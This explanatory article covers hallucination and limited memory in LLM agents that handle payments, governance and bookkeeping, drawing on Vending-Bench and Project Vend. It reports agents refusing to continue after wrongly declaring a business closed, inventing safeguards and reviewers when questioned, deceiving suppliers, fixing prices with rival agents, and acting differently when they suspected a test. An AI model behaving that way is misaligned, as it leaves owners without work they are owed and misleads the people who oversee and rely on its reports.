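# Hallucination and limited memory in LLM agents that handle money and governance

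## Hallucination, limited memory and irreversible actions

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools that let it take actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or ordering a bank transfer. Companies and online communities now use agents for tasks such as paying suppliers, keeping accounts and helping to decide how an organisation votes and spends.

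LLM agents that handle money and governance have two weaknesses that come from their underlying models. The first is hallucination, meaning output stated as fact that neither the model's inputs nor the world supports. The second is limited memory. A model can process only so much text at one time, and the software around it drops or shortens the rest. In a chat, a person can catch a mistake before acting on it, but an agent acts on its own output. If it makes a mistaken payment, the money may be gone before anyone reads the log.

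### The agent loop

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an LLM agent as a language model combined with software such as tools and memory systems, so that it can carry out tasks autonomously. Engineers call that surrounding software the harness. For an agent that pays bills, one turn of the loop runs as follows:

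1. The harness puts together a text containing the owner's instructions, a description of the available tools, the history so far and whatever has just arrived, such as an invoice.
2. The model reads this text and produces either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request to transfer a certain sum to a certain account.
3. The harness passes the request to the bank's software, which moves the money or refuses.
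4. The harness adds the result to the text, and the loop begins again.

The model itself retains nothing between turns. Its next decision can draw only on its training and the text in front of it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) treats that text as the agent's working memory. The model therefore has only a line of text giving the bank balance at the last tool call, and that line does not change when a human colleague makes a payment ten minutes later. If a transfer request times out, the text may not show whether the bank executed it. Unless the harness labels entries by source, an account number copied from a bank record looks the same as one the model made up twenty turns earlier.

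*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two tool results in its history showed the mistake, but nothing in the loop made the agent go back to them.

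### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an influential recent account of the problem, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Suppose the collection contains no errors at all. The model still has to spread its probability over statements it has not seen, and for some of these no pattern separates the true from the false. Kalai and his co-authors make this precise by turning the model into a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. They then prove that

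error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of false statements among those the model generates, the misclassification rate is how often the classifier is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. For birthdays the correction terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates against one right one, and pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate false ones.

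"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors on capital cities, which appear thousands of times. A supplier's account number is a string of arbitrary digits that will rarely appear in the training data even once, so a model is especially likely to get it wrong.

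The theorem covers only pretrained models before any further training. A system that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain, with no separate notion of truth. By that definition, an old balance copied correctly from last month's statement is not a hallucination, though it can still lead to a bad payment.

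Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and his co-authors reviewed give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, any chance of being right makes guessing better than abstaining. A model with a 30% chance, for example, averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so abstaining is much better. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for L = 3. The threshold can be much higher for payments. If a misdirected transfer does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, an agent should act only when it is more than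 99% likely to be right.

Telling a model the stakes does not reliably stop it from guessing when it should abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated the scoring rule with each question. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but at penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, every model scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question.

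Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, responded to the wording of the offer to abstain but hardly at all to the required confidence. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The frontier models in the 2026 study did better, so this result may not carry over to them. Still, an owner who writes "pay only if you are 90% sure" into an agent's instructions has little reason to assume that the agent will apply a 90% threshold.

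Changing the training rewards looks more promising, but the rewards must be set carefully. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026) describes how fixed rewards can make a model abstain far too often. An agent that did this in an accounts department would leave suppliers unpaid.

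Hallucination also occurs when the correct options are in the model's input. Aghzal and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, operate live websites and gave it at each step a list of the actions the page allowed. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Typically the model had settled on a plan, such as searching for a product, and tried to use a search box that the page did not have. Larger models will do better, but the result matters for payments because it shows that a model given the right information may still not use it.

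### What the model can keep in view

The context window is the most text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent that works for weeks produces far more text than any window holds, so its harness has to do something with the surplus.

One method is truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest text. Another is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older history with a short summary, usually written by a model. Compaction loses whatever the summary leaves out, which can include a rule that had not mattered recently. A new session loses even more, because the agent starts with only its basic instructions and any information from earlier sessions that someone has stored outside the context window and the harness loads back in.

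A larger context window does not remove the problem of limited memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates three properties that discussions of agents often conflate: how much text a model can attend to, how many steps a task needs, and whether information lasts from one session to the next. A system with a very long window may retain nothing between sessions. A harness can also run a long task with a short window by summarising or discarding earlier text, though this risks errors.

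Even within the window, some text influences the output more than other text. A model computes each new token by weighting the earlier ones, so thousands of lines about invoices can weaken the influence of a spending limit stated once, much earlier. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect of length alone by giving models an error-free conversation history. Accuracy was still lower at the hundredth turn than at the start, although the drop almost disappeared in the largest models tested, which had more than 200 billion parameters.

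Agents also seem to keep track of details better when something draws their attention to them. *ASIWorld* (2026) found that most agents in a survival simulation eventually recovered from errors the environment reported, but tended to lose details when no error message prompted them. They completed steps with a visible progress counter more reliably than small closing steps without one. A duty to ask the manager before a large payment is similarly easy to forget, since the bank returns no error message when the agent skips it.

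### Four causes of a wrong payment

Suppose an agent pays a small firm's bills. A standing rule, which stays in force throughout, requires it to get the manager's approval for any payment above $5,000. A paper supplier sends an invoice for $6,200. The agent can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Cause | What happens | Where the correct information is |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The invoice file does not open properly. The model produces a plausible account number and the agent pays into it. | On the invoice |
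| Missing fact | The agent paid this invoice two days ago, but that entry has dropped out of the context window. It pays again. | In the bank's ledger |
| Lost rule | Compaction kept the list of unpaid invoices and left out the $5,000 limit. The agent pays without asking. | In the owner's original instructions |
| Outdated fact | The history gives a balance of $9,000, read on Monday. The rent has gone out since, and the payment overdraws the account. | In the bank's ledger, as it stands now |

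The firm's bank statement shows a bad transfer in every case, but the remedies differ. Searching past payments would have prevented the double payment, but it would not recover the lost rule if the agent had no reason to search for one. Better notes would preserve the rule, but they would also preserve Monday's outdated balance. The agent has to check the balance in the system of record, the authoritative source, immediately before paying. A list of approved payees outside the model would stop the payment to the invented account number, regardless of the model's output.

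One cause can also lead to another. When an account number is missing, a model that has learned to guess will often invent one. These causes don't explain every failure, because an agent that has the right invoice, rule and balance may still choose badly. When Wang and colleagues classified the origins of 95 failed agent runs, they kept a separate category for wrong decisions made on adequate information. Those decisions and fabrications were the most common faults.

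### Long tasks and compounding errors

Paying one invoice takes a few steps, but running a firm's payments for a month takes hundreds, so small error rates compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is about 37%.

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless run falls to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step, which gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore allow much longer tasks. The calculation assumes, as they state, that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects itself.

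In their own experiment, the assumption of constant, independent accuracy failed. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then altered the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history held, the more errors the model made afterwards, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that write out their reasoning before answering, as most current frontier models do, did not show this effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

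The tendency of errors to cause further errors does not change the 37% chance of an error-free run, because it takes effect only after a first error. That chance falls because accuracy declines with length even when the history contains no errors, as described above. Errors that cause further errors matter in the other 63% of runs, where the outcome depends on whether the agent notices and repairs the mistake.

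Agents often recover from errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs of agents that work by typing commands into a computer. In 39% to 44% of these runs, depending on how the agent had been trained, the agent hit an error, then diagnosed and fixed it. A compounding calculation that treats any error as final would have counted all of these runs as failures. Recovery can take many attempts, though. One model in *ASIWorld* was rejected 468 times for choosing an invalid site before it succeeded on seven siting commands.

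In the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that the original fault typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the history contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty information. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs. The command-line study counts only successes and this one only failures, so neither shows how often agents recover. Together they suggest that recovery depends on how obvious the error is, since a false belief about who has been paid, unlike a failed command, can go unnoticed for the rest of the task.

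### Irreversible actions and governance tasks

An irreversible action is one whose effects the agent and its owner cannot undo by their own means. Sending an email is irreversible, while deleting a draft from a folder with backups is not. A transfer that only the recipient can return is also irreversible, though payment methods differ in whether the sender can reverse a payment. An honest supplier may refund a double payment, but the payment still counts as irreversible if the firm cannot make the refund happen by itself.

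If only 5 of an agent's 100 steps are irreversible, and each of those is right 99% of the time, all five are right in about 95% of runs. The agent can still correct errors in the other 95 steps before they affect a payment. But early errors have plenty of time to affect one, so checking the accumulated facts is most useful just before an irreversible action.

Software engineers normally deal with failures by restoring a program to an earlier saved state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. Restoring an agent after it has made a payment can lead it to pay again, because the restore erases its record of the transfer without reversing the transfer. Conventional payment software guards against such repeats by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service recognises a second copy. But an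 agent's model writes the request afresh, possibly with a different amount or description, so the old key may no longer match.

Similar problems arise in governance tasks, in which a person or an agent makes decisions for an organisation under its rules, such as approving a budget, voting on a proposal or awarding a grant. Some of these organisations are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which members vote on proposals and programs on a blockchain control the funds. A governance decision can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right, if the agent has lost the rule on who may decide, by what majority or up to what sum. A member may be able to change a mistaken vote until the poll closes, but once the vote has released money from the treasury, the organisation may be unable to recover it without outside help.

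Having a second agent approve the first one's decisions offers less protection than it seems to. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can share the same weaknesses, and that agents tend to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. If both agents work from a summary that omits a rule, the approver lacks that rule too.

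## Running a vending business, simulated and real

Vending machines have become a common test for LLM agents that handle money. The agent orders drinks and snacks, fills the machine, sets prices, collects the cash and pays a small daily fee. Each task is easy, but doing them for months is hard because an agent that is wrong about its stock or bank balance will keep making bad decisions until it checks. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI agents, has studied the problem in simulation since February 2025 and also with real machines in company offices.

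### The original simulation

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The agent paid a fee of $2 a day for the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent found wholesalers through a search engine and ordered by email, giving the quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the wholesaler to charge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the wholesalers' replies using information about real companies. The goods reached the agent's storage a few days later. A sub-agent stood in for the human worker who would stock the machine, collect the cash and change the prices.

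The simulation used a formula in place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o set a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a change in price. The simulation then adjusted sales for the day of the week, season, weather and product variety, and added random noise.

The model's input included only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, the agent had three kinds of persistent memory with no set size limit. The scratchpad held free-form notes. The key-value store filed a piece of text under a label, such as a supplier's name, and returned it when the agent asked for that label. The vector database turned each stored text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the agent could search for notes similar to a question. The agent had to choose to save information in these tools and later to retrieve it.

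Each model was meant to do the task five times. One person with no prior knowledge of the task did it once, for five hours, typing messages and choosing tools in place of the model. The score was net worth, calculated as cash in hand plus cash still in the machine plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

| Operator | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average day sales stopped | Average day the history filled |
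|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
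| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

All of these models are now old, and the table is useful mainly for showing how widely results varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in its worst. The human did better than every model's worst run. However, there was only one human run, which can't show how much people vary, and five runs gave a model more chances of a bad one. The participant said they would have been very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried.

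Net worth also made some of the winners look more successful than they were. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In the Sonnet run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low, although it could have refilled the machine from storage. The scoring counted the growing stock of unsold goods at full wholesale price.

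### How one run collapsed

Most of the collapses began with the same small mistake. When an agent placed an order, it received a confirmation email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent treated the goods as delivered, although they might not arrive until later in the day, and told the sub-agent to fill the machine. The goods were not in storage yet, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agents tended to interpret this error as a sign of something much worse, whereas a person would have waited for the delivery email or checked storage again that evening.

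In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent decided that the whole system had failed. It had also wrongly believed that the run would end after ten days without sales, when the actual rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a nonexistent support team and emailed an "Executive Team" for help. Then it announced that it had closed the business.

The simulation had no way to close a business, so the $2 daily fee continued. The agent's history now contained its own statements that the business had closed, so the fee looked like theft, and the agent reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to continue its mission, it refused because it said the business was dead, and it was still refusing hundreds of messages later. In one of these messages it said it had $476 left, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

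Each step in this sequence follows fairly sensibly from the one before. The fault was at the start, when the agent didn't know whether the order had arrived and guessed. The storage inventory was the system of record for this, and the agent had a tool for reading it. Once the guess was in the history, later messages repeated it and built on it. This differs from the compounding of many small, unrelated errors.

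Other models made the same mistake and failed in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, cutting its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second, and at one point demanded $30,926.50.

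A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure early in one run and spent hundreds of messages on complaints and stories about itself. Eventually it reread an email and noticed that the email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales. The evidence had been in its inbox for some time. Similarly, most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied already had evidence against the original error in their history.

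These collapses lost little of the starting money, and no Sonnet run ended more than $24 below its starting balance. The larger loss was months of missed sales. The emails would have mattered more in a real business, because nobody can unsend a false accusation to a supplier or a report to the police.

### Failures and the full context window

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents broke down because their context had grown too long. They concluded that the failures did not seem to come from memory limits, but their evidence supports only a narrower conclusion.

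Vending-Bench tested GPT-4o mini with 10,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, in addition to the standard 30,000. Agents with more history did worse, and those with less did not use their notes more. The ranking of the three sizes is uncertain because the test covered one weak model, with five runs per setting and large differences between runs. But even the agents with 10,000 tokens declined over time, and every model in the study could accept at least 100,000, so input length alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

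The other part compares the day the history filled with the day sales stopped. If a lengthening history caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped while the history was still growing. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the history filled, by an average of 2 to 51 days depending on the model. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

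That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its history on day 111. Its average and lowest results are identical, so they probably come from a single run. The correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81.

An agent that breaks down and stops moving on to the next day will fill its message history early, so even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that a full history causes failure. Sonnet's shortest run went through 1,076 messages in about 18 simulated days, or roughly 60 a day, while an o3-mini run that lasted 222 days averaged about nine messages a day.

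The comparison makes it unlikely that growing input was the only cause, because some agents kept selling for weeks after their input had stopped growing. It does not rule out limited memory in a broader sense. Once the history is full, each new message pushes out an old one, but a lost fact does no harm until the agent next needs it. A gap of 51 days between the history filling up and sales stopping is compatible with that.

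Lost text probably had little to do with the delivery mistake, though. Goods arrived within days of an order, and for eight of the nine models the history took at least a month to fill on average, so the confirmation email would normally still have been in view when the agent misread it.

The comparison also does not rule out poor use of notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day, covering sales, stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but never read any of it back. Writing the summaries may have helped the model to reason, as Backlund and Petersson suggest, but without rereading them it could not recover facts that had dropped out of its history. The human participant used the same scratchpad to record suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, the kind of detail that a model tends to invent when it is missing.

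To determine how much memory contributed, someone would have to examine individual runs, not just averages across them, to see when a particular fact left the history and what the agent did the next time it needed that fact.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but extends the task to a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It also makes the business harder to run, partly because of what the company had seen with its real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, or agree to one thing and deliver another. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts.

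According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary on a small website, the agent's instructions state that payments are irreversible and that the harness automatically trims the history to 69,000 tokens. These conditions make the test much closer to handling real payments. If an agent pays a dishonest supplier and makes no note of it, the trimming will eventually remove the record, and the agent may pay the same supplier again.

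Scores have risen quickly. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average for a model running a machine by itself, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported three more solo averages, each from six runs: $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The earlier Grok 4.3 finished with $35. Newer models do not always do better, though, as the older Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182, more than Opus 5.5.

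Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. Because the $63,000 is a calculated figure, it is a rougher benchmark than the human run in the original test.

Hallucination and forgetting don't explain the whole gap. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the 2025 test all the models slowed down noticeably after about 120 days. The leaders now stand out because they work steadily and buy at low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, notes that end results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, a problem it shares with similar tests of online stores, such as Merchant-Bench, and of supermarkets.

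Even strong models still make some memory errors. When Andon Labs checked what agents had told suppliers about prices, it found that "models misremember prices all the time". It therefore counted a false statement as a lie only if the true price was in the context window when the model made the statement, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose. The rule is also useful outside this test because it separates forgetting from deliberate misstatement. Recent concern about these agents has shifted towards deliberate misconduct, including deceiving suppliers and fixing prices with competitors.

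Price-fixing arises in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location. Its scores are not comparable with solo scores, because the agents compete for the same customers. In four games between the three newest models, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. News reports sometimes confuse solo and competitive scores. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's result in a competition, but that is the model's solo average on Andon Labs' leaderboard.

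Another problem is that the test is now old enough for models to have possibly read about it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November. The model suspected throughout that it was being tested, and recalled from the original paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices. A low score like this one may reflect how the model behaves when it suspects a test more than how it would run a shop.

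### Hallucinations in a real shop

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, which makes Claude, put an agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius also had a tool for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not have fitted in the context window.

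Claudius took payments through the app Venmo, and in its clearest hallucination it told customers for a time to pay into an account it had invented. Anthropic gives no figure for money lost this way. The theory of Kalai and colleagues would predict this kind of mistake for an arbitrary detail such as an account name. The mistake also shows that an agent can misdirect money without the power to send it, if customers act on a wrong message in a chat.

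On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

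Claudius seems to have used the date, April 1, to explain its behavior. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security at which someone said it had been modified to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke, but no such meeting took place. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to work.

Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or why it ended. Claudius had been told some false things about its situation, such as that it was using email when its messages went through Slack, but Anthropic does not identify this as the cause. The invented meeting is the most worrying detail for anyone who relies on an agent's notes, because persistent memory keeps whatever the agent writes down, and the agent cannot easily distinguish false notes from true ones in a later session.

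By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, and had used six models to run them. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes two common reasons these agents gave customers false information, for example about the status of a special order. Either the correct information no longer fitted in the context window, or the agent did not use the tool that would have checked its claim. When a customer objected, the agent usually apologised and corrected itself.

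When questioned about things they had made up, some agents invented more details. One that ran on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it filled Amazon shopping carts with a script that stopped before the final click, so that a human would always approve the purchase. It had no such script, but as the questions continued, it gave the tool a name and listed its inputs. Another agent, on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, described a pricing team in which at least two people reviewed every price change. When asked who they were, it noted in its reasoning that it had no names to give, but it still gave four names in its answer.

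Andon Labs lists both cases under deception but concedes that deception is hard to distinguish from hallucination and forgetfulness. The second looks more deliberate, since the model's reasoning included a note that it had no information to rely on. The practical danger to an owner is similar in both cases, because each agent described a safeguard that did not exist. An owner who asks an agent how it controls spending needs to check the answer against the software.

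### Bad deals

Most of Claudius's losses in the first phase had little to do with invented facts. The steepest fall in the shop's value came after Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, which had started as a joke among employees, and sold them at a loss. Anthropic explains that Claudius quoted prices for such items without doing any research, so it was missing a fact it could have looked up, namely what the items cost.

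Persuasion is a separate problem. Employees talked Claudius into offering discount codes, lowering prices it had quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have lost track of the decision, which better notes would help prevent, or customers may have persuaded it again, which notes would not address.

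Andon Labs describes a more extreme case, in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1 and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000.

The agent had the relevant figures throughout and eventually multiplied them correctly, but it still called the arrangement a brilliant business move. Neither retrieval nor a longer memory would have helped. A fixed rule in the shop's software against selling below cost would have prevented the truck and the credit, however persuasive the customer was.

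The damage in this case was reversible. When a customer questioned whether the sale was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the Happy Hour orders. A shop can withdraw store credit or a promise to deliver goods, even if this annoys the customer, but it can't take back money it has already sent to a supplier.

### Later phases and the newspaper trial

In the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, and had new tools for tracking customers and orders. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also create payment links, so it could collect money before ordering and no longer had to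 write out an account name from memory. It still couldn't make purchases itself, so a person checked each one first.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective improvements was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying to a customer's request for a new product. Prices went up and waiting times grew longer, but both became more realistic. This matches the diagnosis of the first phase, which attributed some of the worst sales to the lack of such a check. It is impossible to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many of them at about the same time and its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

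Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, which did not help much. This second agent, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and could approve or refuse Claudius's financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues had warned of this weakness in agents that supervise one another.

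Claudius also remained easy to fool. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, it accepted without evidence an employee's claim that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in to restore control. Claudius got the vote count from an employee rather than hallucinating it, but no employee had told it that the vote was to choose a chief executive. It lost track of what the vote was for, an error that would be far more serious in an organisation whose votes release money.

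In another case, both agents were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later. Neither had looked for a law against it. Before anyone signed anything, an employee who happened to know about the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, told them that it bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

Anthropic then sought less friendly customers and handed control of Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the set-ups from both phases and found several creative ways to get free goods. Because the reporters were trying to break the system, the trial shows how well Claudius resisted pressure but provides little evidence of how often it would invent a fact for an ordinary customer. The blog remio, run by a software vendor, argues that the database behind a vending machine that customers had tricked should never have allowed the agent to set prices to zero.

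Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had grown into AI-run shops and cafes by mid-2026. Andon Labs has since tested agents that start their own companies. Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five online businesses on November 30, 2026. Each business had $1,000, a real bank account and a debit card, and the agents had no human help.

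All fifteen results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* were losses, ranging from $18 to $503, with twelve sales in total. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The test lasted just over three days, and few new companies make a profit that quickly, so these losses are not evidence of hallucination or forgetting. Spending very little was the best strategy any of the models found, because they had little time to earn the money back.

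## Keeping a company's accounts

An agent that keeps accounts gets fewer signs that its records are wrong than one that runs a shop, which can sometimes tell from an empty shelf or a late delivery. A wrong entry in the accounts looks much like a right one, and later figures build on it. Two benchmarks have tested agents on this work: AccountingBench, from the AI research team Penrose, in July 2025, and APEX-Accounting, from the evaluation company Mercor, a year later.

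### Closing the books

A company records its transactions in a ledger and assigns each one to an account, such as sales, rent or debts to customers. At the end of the month a bookkeeper closes the books, which means completing the ledger, checking it against outside records and finalizing the month's figures.

One of these checks is the bank reconciliation, which compares the company's ledger with its bank statement. Suppose the ledger shows a bank balance of $27,000 but the statement shows $27,500. Both records are right if the company has sent a supplier a $500 cheque that the supplier hasn't cashed yet. If nobody can explain the difference, at least one record is wrong.

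A bank reconciliation checks amounts, so it can miss a transaction recorded in the wrong account. Under accrual accounting, a firm counts income in the month it does the work, regardless of when the customer pays. Suppose a design firm starts January with $20,000 in the bank. That month it does $10,000 of work, collects the money and spends $9,000. A client also pays $6,000 in advance for a February job. In February the firm does that job and $4,000 of other work, collects the $4,000 immediately and spends another $9,000. The advance is a debt to the client until the firm has done the job, but the bookkeeper records it as January sales.

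| | January, correct | January, as recorded | February, correct | February, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Costs | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
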